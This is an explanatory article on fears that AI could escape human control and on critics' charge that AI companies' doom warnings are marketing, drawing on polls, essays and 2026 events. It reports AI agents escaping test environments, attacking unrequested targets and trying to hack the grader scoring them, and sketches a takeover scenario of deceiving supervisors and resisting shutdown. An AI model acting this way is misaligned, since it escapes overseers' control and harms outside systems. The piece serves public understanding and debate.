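# Fears of losing control of AI and the charge that they are marketing

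## Skynet, loss of control and public fear of AI

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can regain it only through extreme sacrifice. The idea is old in science fiction. By the autumn of 2026, most Americans in several national polls said they feared that AI might threaten human survival or harm people of its own accord. Some of the starkest warnings came from frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general models. Because these companies also sell the models, many critics call the warnings marketing. They argue that warnings of AI catastrophe serve the companies' commercial interests, whether or not the people who give the warnings believe them.

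### The film and the researchers' scenario

The popular image of a machine out of control is Skynet, from James Cameron's films *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). In the films, the United States gives a computer network called Skynet control of its strategic weapons. Skynet becomes self-aware, and when its frightened operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war. It then builds armed robots to hunt the survivors and sends one, in human form, back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the resistance. People who speak of a Skynet-style scenario usually mean only that a machine becomes self-aware and turns on humanity.

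The scenario that worries AI researchers starts from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its developers or users intended. The system doesn't have to be conscious or hostile, or have a body. "In effect" describes its behaviour and leaves open whether it wants anything, much as one can say that a chess program is after the opponent's king without crediting it with feelings. A misaligned system that is also very capable and has access to computers and money could do great damage while pursuing a goal that nobody chose for it.

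Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the possible steps: such a system could mislead its supervisors, copy itself, get round safeguards and stop others from switching it off. In the worst version, AI systems also take over the work of improving AI, and do it faster than people can understand or contain. All of this could happen inside data centres. The films are close to the researchers' concerns on one point, since Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off. Researchers have a more practical reason to expect resistance to shutdown, which is that a system cannot finish any task once it has been switched off.

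Axios lists misuse separately, as the risk that people with bad intentions could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. In those cases somebody does control the AI, but it is the wrong person. Loss of control also differs from existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Software that spread uncontrollably across the internet and cost billions to clear up could be a loss of control without threatening the species. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI's help might threaten the species even if every AI system involved did exactly as its users told it. Public argument tends to group all these risks together as "doom", and people in the field share personal estimates of its probability, half-jokingly called "p(doom)".

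Some people who warn about AI have tried to distance their warnings from the films. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and had made a backlash inevitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice". In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what goes on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. This view is more sober than Skynet, but it makes careful developers a large part of the remedy. Because Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, the argument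 won't reassure a critic who suspects marketing.

### The resignation of September 2026

The argument reached the general public within a week. During the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. On Tuesday 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on the social platform X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining there, and before that at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his accusation that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Coxon wrote that AI's own builders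 "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Coxon evidently expected the charge. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His answer is sound but incomplete, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months and still holds equity in OpenAI. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

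Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this class of technology.

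Researchers had resigned from both companies over safety before, to much smaller audiences. This case differed because a research leader at Anthropic publicly agreed with the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, wrote on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. The 10% figure is his own judgement, and he offered no calculation for it, but he is responsible for the work he was describing.

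The view count on Coxon's first post passed 100 million overnight and had reached 169 million by 13 September, according to the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Paddo thinks the post spread more because serving employees agreed with it than because of its message. Sceptics had noticed, paddo also reports, that Coxon posted his thread 18 minutes after the *Wall Street Journal* had quoted him in an exclusive, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. If they are right, somebody planned the publicity, but that doesn't show that an AI company did. Coxon would have had good reason to brief a newspaper first if he wanted to warn the public.

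Amodei responded on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and the next day, as paddo quotes him, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In the essay, he calls on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and gives two reasons. First, he writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance.

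The economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is grim, but it resembles the researchers' scenario much more than the films, and everything the earlier agents did can be described without supposing that they hated anybody.

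Coxon had floated a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Amodei proposed a milder approach, "pacing", which he writes does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would give outside evaluators standing, employee-like access to check their safety practices, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei mentions in the essay that Anthropic's earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage.

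Those accusations returned immediately. Axios reported that Hubinger's post struck many people as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The two readings contradict each other, but the same few sentences supported both. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for *Fortune*, began with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and complained that Coxon had not told anyone what to do about it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, "even if we grant" that Amodei's concern is genuine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam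 Altman, and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal, but their support did little to reassure people who already thought the companies were writing their own rules.

### What pollsters asked, and what people answered

Within days, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online for Politico, between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Journalists described the combined 63% in loosely different terms. Politico's phrase was "a real possibility", as quoted in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Futurism used a stronger headline for the same result, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). People who call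 the risk moderate are hardly terrified. Without them the figure is 37%, compared with the 22% who, according to Landymore, saw a very small risk or none.

The highest figure came from a softer question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A person can reasonably be somewhat concerned about a potential threat while thinking it very unlikely.

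YouGov's standard question is starker, asking how concerned people are, if at all, by the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 46% chose one of the two most concerned answers. On 20 November, 43% of 1,989 adults did so (YouGov, 2023). Events since then must explain some of the gap between those figures and Quinnipiac's 73%, but probably not all of it, because in YouGov's 2026 results the figure was 61% even among liberals, who were much more worried than conservatives.

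Being concerned about extinction is also different from expecting it. In YouGov polling, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 70% said the same of nuclear weapons. Far fewer people expect extinction through AI when the question sets a time limit. The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults on 14 April 2023, partly to replicate a recent YouGov survey. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction through AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Eleven days earlier, nearly half of YouGov's respondents had been concerned about the end of the human race. The two results are compatible, but headlines based on them could give opposite impressions of public opinion.

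Other answers depend on which options a poll offers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 US adult citizens choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. When YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race, which suggests that part of the worry is about technology in general. When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. The scenario at the centre of the loss-of-control debate was therefore the greater concern for a third of the public, even in a month when it filled the news. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, of 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but harm includes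 much more than extinction. The same poll found that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 October, reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, so loss of control does not stand out as a special fear. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, mentioned *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it, but his own chief worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. One driver's comment cannot establish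 how far films have shaped public opinion.

Concern about AI has also split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans surveyed from 18 to 21 September called the risks of AI very serious.

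Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar swap between the parties. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. The reason may be that Donald Trump, who has promoted AI and dismissed talk of existential risk, became president in between, though none of these surveys tests that explanation. The companies' warnings alone would not easily explain the pattern, since supporters of both parties could have heard them.

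Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tried to measure how people's views change when they hear the case for existential risk from AI at length, which polls taken at a distance cannot show. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke, and Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, chaired the conversation and raised counterarguments. Before and after the talk, audience members estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They were asked to assume that companies developed AI largely without outside interference, which may well have raised their estimates.

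Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard little of the arguments before, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up, but ten people are too few to draw a conclusion from.

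The participants had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and their initial estimates were far higher than a general sample would probably give. The speaker also co-wrote the study, and some listeners may have felt pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard. The result supports the modest claim that an hour of argument can shift newcomers towards the speaker's view, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument might get the same result.

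### Three questions in one

Politico's pollster also asked whether AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it. About half of the respondents thought they do, while 26% thought such statements were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. A warning can be both sincere and useful as marketing, so it is a mistake to treat the two as alternatives, as the poll question and most of the public argument do. A chief executive may be frightened of what the company is building and also notice that the fear impresses investors.

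The dispute involves three separate questions: whether the speakers are sincere, whether the warnings profit them or their companies, and whether the warnings are true. Answering one does not settle the others. Coxon's unvested shares are evidence that he meant what he wrote, but sincere people are often wrong. Karpf's remarks about the flotation concern profit, and he was willing to grant sincerity for the sake of argument. A warning could also be true even if the person giving it did not believe it and only wanted to sell something.

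Many people already seem to make this distinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll of American adults, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about AI and human survival. At least 47% must therefore have both distrusted those leaders and shared the fear that some of them had been voicing.

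## The argument that warnings of catastrophe sell AI

The most common form of the marketing charge is that warnings of catastrophe work as advertisements for AI. Critics often call this criti-hype, a word that Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

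### What Vinsel was criticising

Vinsel was criticizing academics and journalists who warn about other people's products, not companies that warn about their own. In his view, many of them believed technology firms' promises and recast them as dangers. If a company promised software that could steer people's behaviour, the critic described the horrors of a society steered by it, and neither asked whether the software worked. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel made a related complaint in 2024, that academics who deplore the harms of technology often choose to study heavily promoted inventions that few people use yet and that cannot be causing much harm.

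*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, gives a good example. The US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition systems to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. His worry might lead to a ban on police use at protests, but such a ban would not help a job applicant rejected by the same unreliable software, and it would support the manufacturers' claim that their products can read emotions. The paper uses two borrowed phrases to describe the senator's mistake, saying he attended to "wishful worries" at the expense of "actual agonies".

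Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recalls a similar point that the journalist Joseph Bernstein made about Facebook. People who blamed Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 election on manipulation through Facebook thought they were attacking the company. They were also telling advertisers that messages on Facebook could change how people behave, which is what Facebook sells them.

The word has since changed its meaning. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) applies it to an industry that says its own product could wipe out humanity. Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of technology. The critics Vinsel had in mind helped the companies by accident, whereas a company that criticises itself may intend the publicity. Vinsel's essay therefore supports the claim that alarm can act as publicity,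 but it is not evidence that AI companies raise the alarm for that purpose.

### The argument in its strongest form

The sales argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim that a technology could kill everyone is also a claim that it is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay for powerful technology.
3. A company sounds more credible when it warns about its product than when it boasts about it.
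4. So a company that warns of catastrophe promotes its product, and does so more persuasively than it could by praising it.

An obvious objection is that companies with dangerous products usually hide the danger. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette executives decided in December 1953 to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He thinks the AI industry does the reverse and floods the debate with possible future risks. Defenders of the sales argument can reply that the danger of cigarettes was no part of their appeal, whereas the AI abilities that frighten people are supposed to be the same ones that the companies sell. The technology writer Brian Merchant, quoted by Techdirt, described OpenAI as selling "fearsome power", which a frightening reputation can only enhance.

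Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing." He argued that the fear that AI will threaten humanity is distant, but businesses and schools that have not adopted it have a more immediate fear of being left behind, which might lead them to buy it. He expected governments to reason the same way and conclude that they had better not let China get there first.

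The clearest argument about credibility comes from a marketing blog, The State of AI. Its *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) points out that a company praising its product sounds as though it is selling something, while a company soberly describing the product's dangers sounds as though it is telling the truth. This is reasonable, because people discount what speakers say in their own favour and give extra weight to what they say against themselves.

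The argument has two weak points. Its first premise is true of a superintelligence that outwits everybody, but a technology can be dangerous without being clever. In one catastrophe that Calo describes, people give AI control over infrastructure, defence and markets, and a series of improbable accidents then causes everything to collapse. An unreliable system could cause that, and warning people that a system is unreliable would be poor publicity for it.

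The second premise has a more serious problem, because customers pay for power they can use. A model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software is dangerous and valuable for the same reason. But in a loss-of-control scenario, the system might pursue something nobody asked for, and a buyer would normally regard that as a defect. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report on its fear that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. He means to show how absurd such publicity is, and he calls the AI companies' version "doom trolling". His comparison also suggests that the publicity ought not to work, since Ford's report would presumably do serious harm to truck sales. Warnings about loss of control would sell AI only if the suggestion of power attracted buyers more than the suggestion of disobedience put them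 off, which may be true but would have to be shown.

The advantage in credibility may also fade. Once listeners suspect a warning is a sales technique, they will trust it no more than a boast. A quarter of the people in Politico's September poll already thought such statements were marketing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the bind this creates for the companies. If they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing.

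People who make the sales argument disagree about whether those who issue the warnings believe them. Some think the executives are pretending, some think they are sincere and the warnings sell AI anyway, and some think the industry fills up with sincere believers because their beliefs serve its interests. Different evidence would count against each version.

### Executives who do not believe what they say

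The simplest version of the argument is that the warnings are a bluff. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, quotes a post in which Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" that "techbros" had been spreading for more than a decade "as a PR game". The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) is more careful in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, and does not call anyone a liar, though his title comes close. He argues that stories of rogue agents and civilisational disaster bring in press coverage and impress investors, that they resemble the plot of a science fiction film, and that the industry is not a trustworthy source on where its technology is heading.

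Newport argues that the companies' conduct is indefensible whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they believe that their products might destroy the economy or the species, he says, the only moral course is to stop at once and do everything possible to stop their competitors. If they don't believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders. But his argument leaves out the belief, which Coxon had described, that competitors would carry on anyway. That belief may be self-serving or mistaken, but a person who holds it can fear the danger and keep working without contradiction. So the companies' failure to stop is only weak evidence that they are bluffing.

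Private documents would be the best test of the bluff theory. They would prove it false for an executive who expressed the same fear to colleagues, with nobody to impress, and true for one who laughed at the public's alarm. Without such documents, the timing of the early warnings helps. Seymour's essay itself reports that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, before it had anything to sell. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies to the claim that Elon Musk raised the alarm to increase sales by pointing out that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made that accusation. The donation is decent evidence of what Musk thought at the time, though $10 million was not a great sacrifice for him. It is much weaker evidence of what he or any other executive thinks now, after building an AI business.

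The bluff theory is least plausible for researchers. Calo thinks the warnings are superb marketing, but he knows many of the people who signed the 2023 statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he believes most of them are genuinely concerned. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode divides the industry into engineers who have read a lot of science fiction and frightened themselves, and executives who want to make their software look more capable than it is. If he is right, we can't infer from the sincerity of a researcher such as Coxon that the chief executive is sincere too.

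A variant of this theory, that founders don't care whether their warnings are true, is harder to test. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* reports that many investors urge founders to present the most ambitious picture they can, and argues that people who hype a technology are not exactly lying, because they "do not care about categories of truth or falsehood". Such a founder might say one day that AI will cure cancer and the next that it may kill everyone, without a settled opinion about either. Private messages might not help test this, since the founder may be just as indifferent to the truth in private. Steady behaviour over many years, including times when the warning was inconvenient, would be better evidence against this variant.

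### Sincere warnings that sell anyway

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks the warnings have much the same effect whether or not they are sincere. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) writes that they can be "both alarmist and advertising". AI is very expensive and its business model is still speculative, so the companies need people to believe that the technology is good enough to use everywhere. Warnings of catastrophe make it sound that capable, because, as he writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He calls the warnings of Coxon and Amodei part of that pitch, "intentional or not".

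Those last words make most of the usual replies to the theory irrelevant, including Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's candour and Musk's donation, because Serazio is making a claim about the effect of the warnings. To refute him, someone would have to show that they don't have that effect. A researcher could give two groups of business buyers the same description of an AI product, add the maker's warning about loss of control to one group's description, and ask what each group would pay. If the warned group offered no more than the other, Serazio would be wrong about customers, though he might still be right about investors.

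He does not offer a measurement of this kind, and some of his own research counts against the argument. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other advertisements show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or helping with a eulogy. When companies pay for airtime and can choose any message, they seem to promote convenience. He could answer that the warnings of catastrophe are meant for investors and the commercials for households. That is plausible, but the joke about work emails only works if the same customer hears both messages.

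*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a survey of the AI debate, describes how talk of existential risk helps technology companies by making their products look sophisticated and encouraging investment. It adds that media companies profit too, and that academics and charities can promote corporate interests without intending to. This returns to Vinsel's original complaint, because an independent professor who repeats an AI company's warning could be giving the company free publicity. But the same would be true if the professor had checked the warning and found it correct.

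### An industry that rewards believers

A third possibility is that the industry selects for people who produce this publicity, without anyone planning it. People who think AI is the most important and dangerous technology in history are more likely to want to work on it. They will put up with long hours and impress investors who want to hear about enormous stakes, and they may rise faster than colleagues who think language models are only moderately useful. After some years, the senior ranks would be full of people who sincerely held this belief, whether or not it was true.

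The most important part of this account comes from Seymour's *Jacobin* essay. There, unlike in his post, he writes that he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. To explain why anyone would build a technology that they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone, he writes that "The risk is the justification". The builders reason that if conscientious people do not build it under proper constraints, worse people will. The history of the companies fits his account fairly well, since worry about dangerous AI twice led to the founding of another company that develops it. The founders of OpenAI set it up partly out of fear of what Google's DeepMind might do, and Amodei, who had long voiced similar fears, later left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

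Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly argues that venture capitalists can use talk of reducing existential risk to present extreme risk-taking as "an ethical duty rather than a gamble". He uses "deep hype" to mean promises to transform civilisation at some distant, undefined time. Because nobody can check these promises now, they can hold attention and investment for much longer than an ordinary product launch. The term fits vague talk about humanity's destiny better than it fits the warnings of September 2026, which included dates and can therefore be proved wrong.

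In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the technology companies selling AI exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He says they also cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". He complains that journalists have hardly asked where claims about AI come from, because they assume that the people who make the technology must know best.

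Researchers could test the selection theory by looking at careers. The theory would fail if sceptics were hired, funded and promoted as readily as believers. It would also be weaker if equally knowledgeable people whom the industry neither pays nor promotes were just as worried. Phillips argues that many of them are, and points to independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. Some of his examples are weaker than others. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned about systemic risk to the banks' infrastructure, which a person can take seriously without expecting human extinction. Ball mentions a harder case for his own theory, Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers and said in September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The field's culture may have shaped Hinton's views over his long career, but the industry no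 longer pays him.

### Models too dangerous to release

Most of these disputes are about events that have not happened. But when a company withholds a model because of what the model can do, it makes a claim about the present that outsiders can eventually check.

OpenAI set the pattern in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-2 could plausibly continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model because of concerns about malicious uses, such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a much smaller version instead. Many journalists reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. When it published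 the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics still cite the episode as the original false alarm, and it does look exaggerated as a forecast of harm from that model. It is weaker evidence of salesmanship, because OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and said at the time that it wanted AI researchers to start discussing what they should and should not publish. The decision did get OpenAI a great deal of attention, as one would expect from Serazio's version of the argument, whatever OpenAI intended. Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

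Seven years later Amodei's own company did something similar on a larger scale. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available. The main worry was cybersecurity, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws can help attackers break in as well as help defenders repair the flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, mainly for defensive security work, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer models of this class to everybody once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try those safeguards on a less risky model.

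Sam Altman, whose own company had withheld GPT-2, called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it with selling bomb shelters. A company that sells shelters benefits when people expect bombs, and benefits more if it can also make the bombs. The comparison fits Mythos only in part, because the flaws such a model finds already exist in other companies' software, and an attacker might find them with another tool. But Anthropic was making the flaws easier to find and deciding who could look for them first. Altman was also criticizing a competitor's product, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings as self-interested should discount his criticism for the same reason.

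In the same month the BBC published an article by Thomas Germain called *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) highlights Emily Bender's comment in that article. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, saw a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Other independent observers disagreed. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the security risks "really are credible here" and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off, though it meant he could not use the model himself.

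At that point neither side could prove much to the public. Axios points out that the large AI companies work with new models for weeks before anyone else sees them and have early data on future models months in advance, so they often warn about progress that outsiders cannot observe. Outsiders cannot tell an honest warning from a bluff until somebody tests the model or it produces something that others can check.

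Anthropic's later conduct was at least consistent with its stated plan. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, the company made a model called Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September. Fable 5.1 declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other Claude models. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted organisations. The releases also fit a cynic's account, in which five months of free publicity preceded a product launch at $50 per million output tokens (the word fragments by which companies price a model's text).

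### What later findings showed about the claimed abilities

The abilities themselves are easier to judge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use digital signatures to verify who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, which cryptographers usually measure in bits. Each lost bit halves an attacker's work, so losing half the bits makes the keys far more than twice as easy to break. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

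Anthropic reported this result itself, so a critic might reasonably want independent confirmation. The best comes from HAWK's designers, who had good reason to defend their scheme but withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026). Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users in danger. Finding a mathematical weakness in a signature scheme also takes a different skill from finding mistakes in code, which was the work that had worried Anthropic in April. The result does show that the restricted model could do original security research and find a weakness that experts had missed.

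Anthropic and OpenAI made a more consequential announcement on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement, they said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They also said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected. As with GPT-2 and Mythos, the companies were claiming an alarming power that the public could not inspect. But The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, though it also saw no immediate threat.

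The December models were different from the April model, so the finding cannot prove everything Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. But it makes it very hard to argue that the companies' claims about security are bluster. It is also slightly awkward for Altman, whose company was now announcing a dangerous ability and withholding the details, alongside the competitor he had mocked for doing the same.

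These findings weaken some forms of the marketing charge much more than others. Many critics combine the charge with the belief that the technology does not really work. According to Phillips, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat AI as elaborate autocomplete and talk of existential risk as a scam in *The AI Con* (2025). Bode thinks that executives exaggerate what their software can do. In cryptography, at least, the claim that AI is powerful has turned out to be true. Blix and Glimmer, themselves severe critics of the industry, had already warned their allies in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that exposing hype was an inadequate way to understand what AI companies were doing. The findings do not affect Serazio's argument, because an accurate description of a powerful product is still good advertising.

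Loss of control requires more than a confirmed ability. The system must also act against people's intentions, and people must be unable to stop it. The work on HAWK is evidence only about capability. A researcher gave the model a problem, the model solved it, and Anthropic published the answer, so the system did what people wanted throughout. The most direct danger from such an ability is misuse by a criminal or a hostile government.

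The ability still has some bearing on loss of control. Developers confine AI systems partly with passwords, permissions and encryption, and a system that can find weaknesses in these has more ways to escape if it ever tries. It is therefore harder than it was in April to dismiss the scenario on the grounds that the models are too weak to be dangerous. But breaking a signature scheme on request does not show whether a model would try to escape, or whether anyone could stop it.

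## Whether the warnings bring in money

Serazio's version of the sales argument implies that buyers will pay more for AI, or for a share in a company that makes it, after hearing that AI could end civilisation. The evidence about investors, business customers and the general public is mixed.

### What investors said in September

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios asked people who follow the industry for a living whether talk of extinction worried them, and mostly it didn't. In the resulting article, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, says "No" and adds that the end of civilisation doesn't really come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence says the focus is on revenue because these companies have grown so fast. Singh also thinks the attention was what a company wants during a roadshow, the presentations to investors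 before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

Axios also gives a reason why danger might make an AI company more valuable. If the models are powerful enough to threaten people, businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. This is a better argument than Serazio's joke about work emails, because it doesn't depend on buyers confusing danger with usefulness. A bank that expects criminals to use AI to find flaws in its software has a sound reason to buy AI and look for them first, but it has no such reason to buy more AI if it fears that its own system will disobey.

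Other investors saw the danger as a financial risk. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that opinion was "all over the map". Some people feared that the White House would respond to the warnings by taking a stake in the company and diluting the other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about ordinary failures. He mentioned CrowdStrike, which lost a good part of its market value after releasing a flawed software update.

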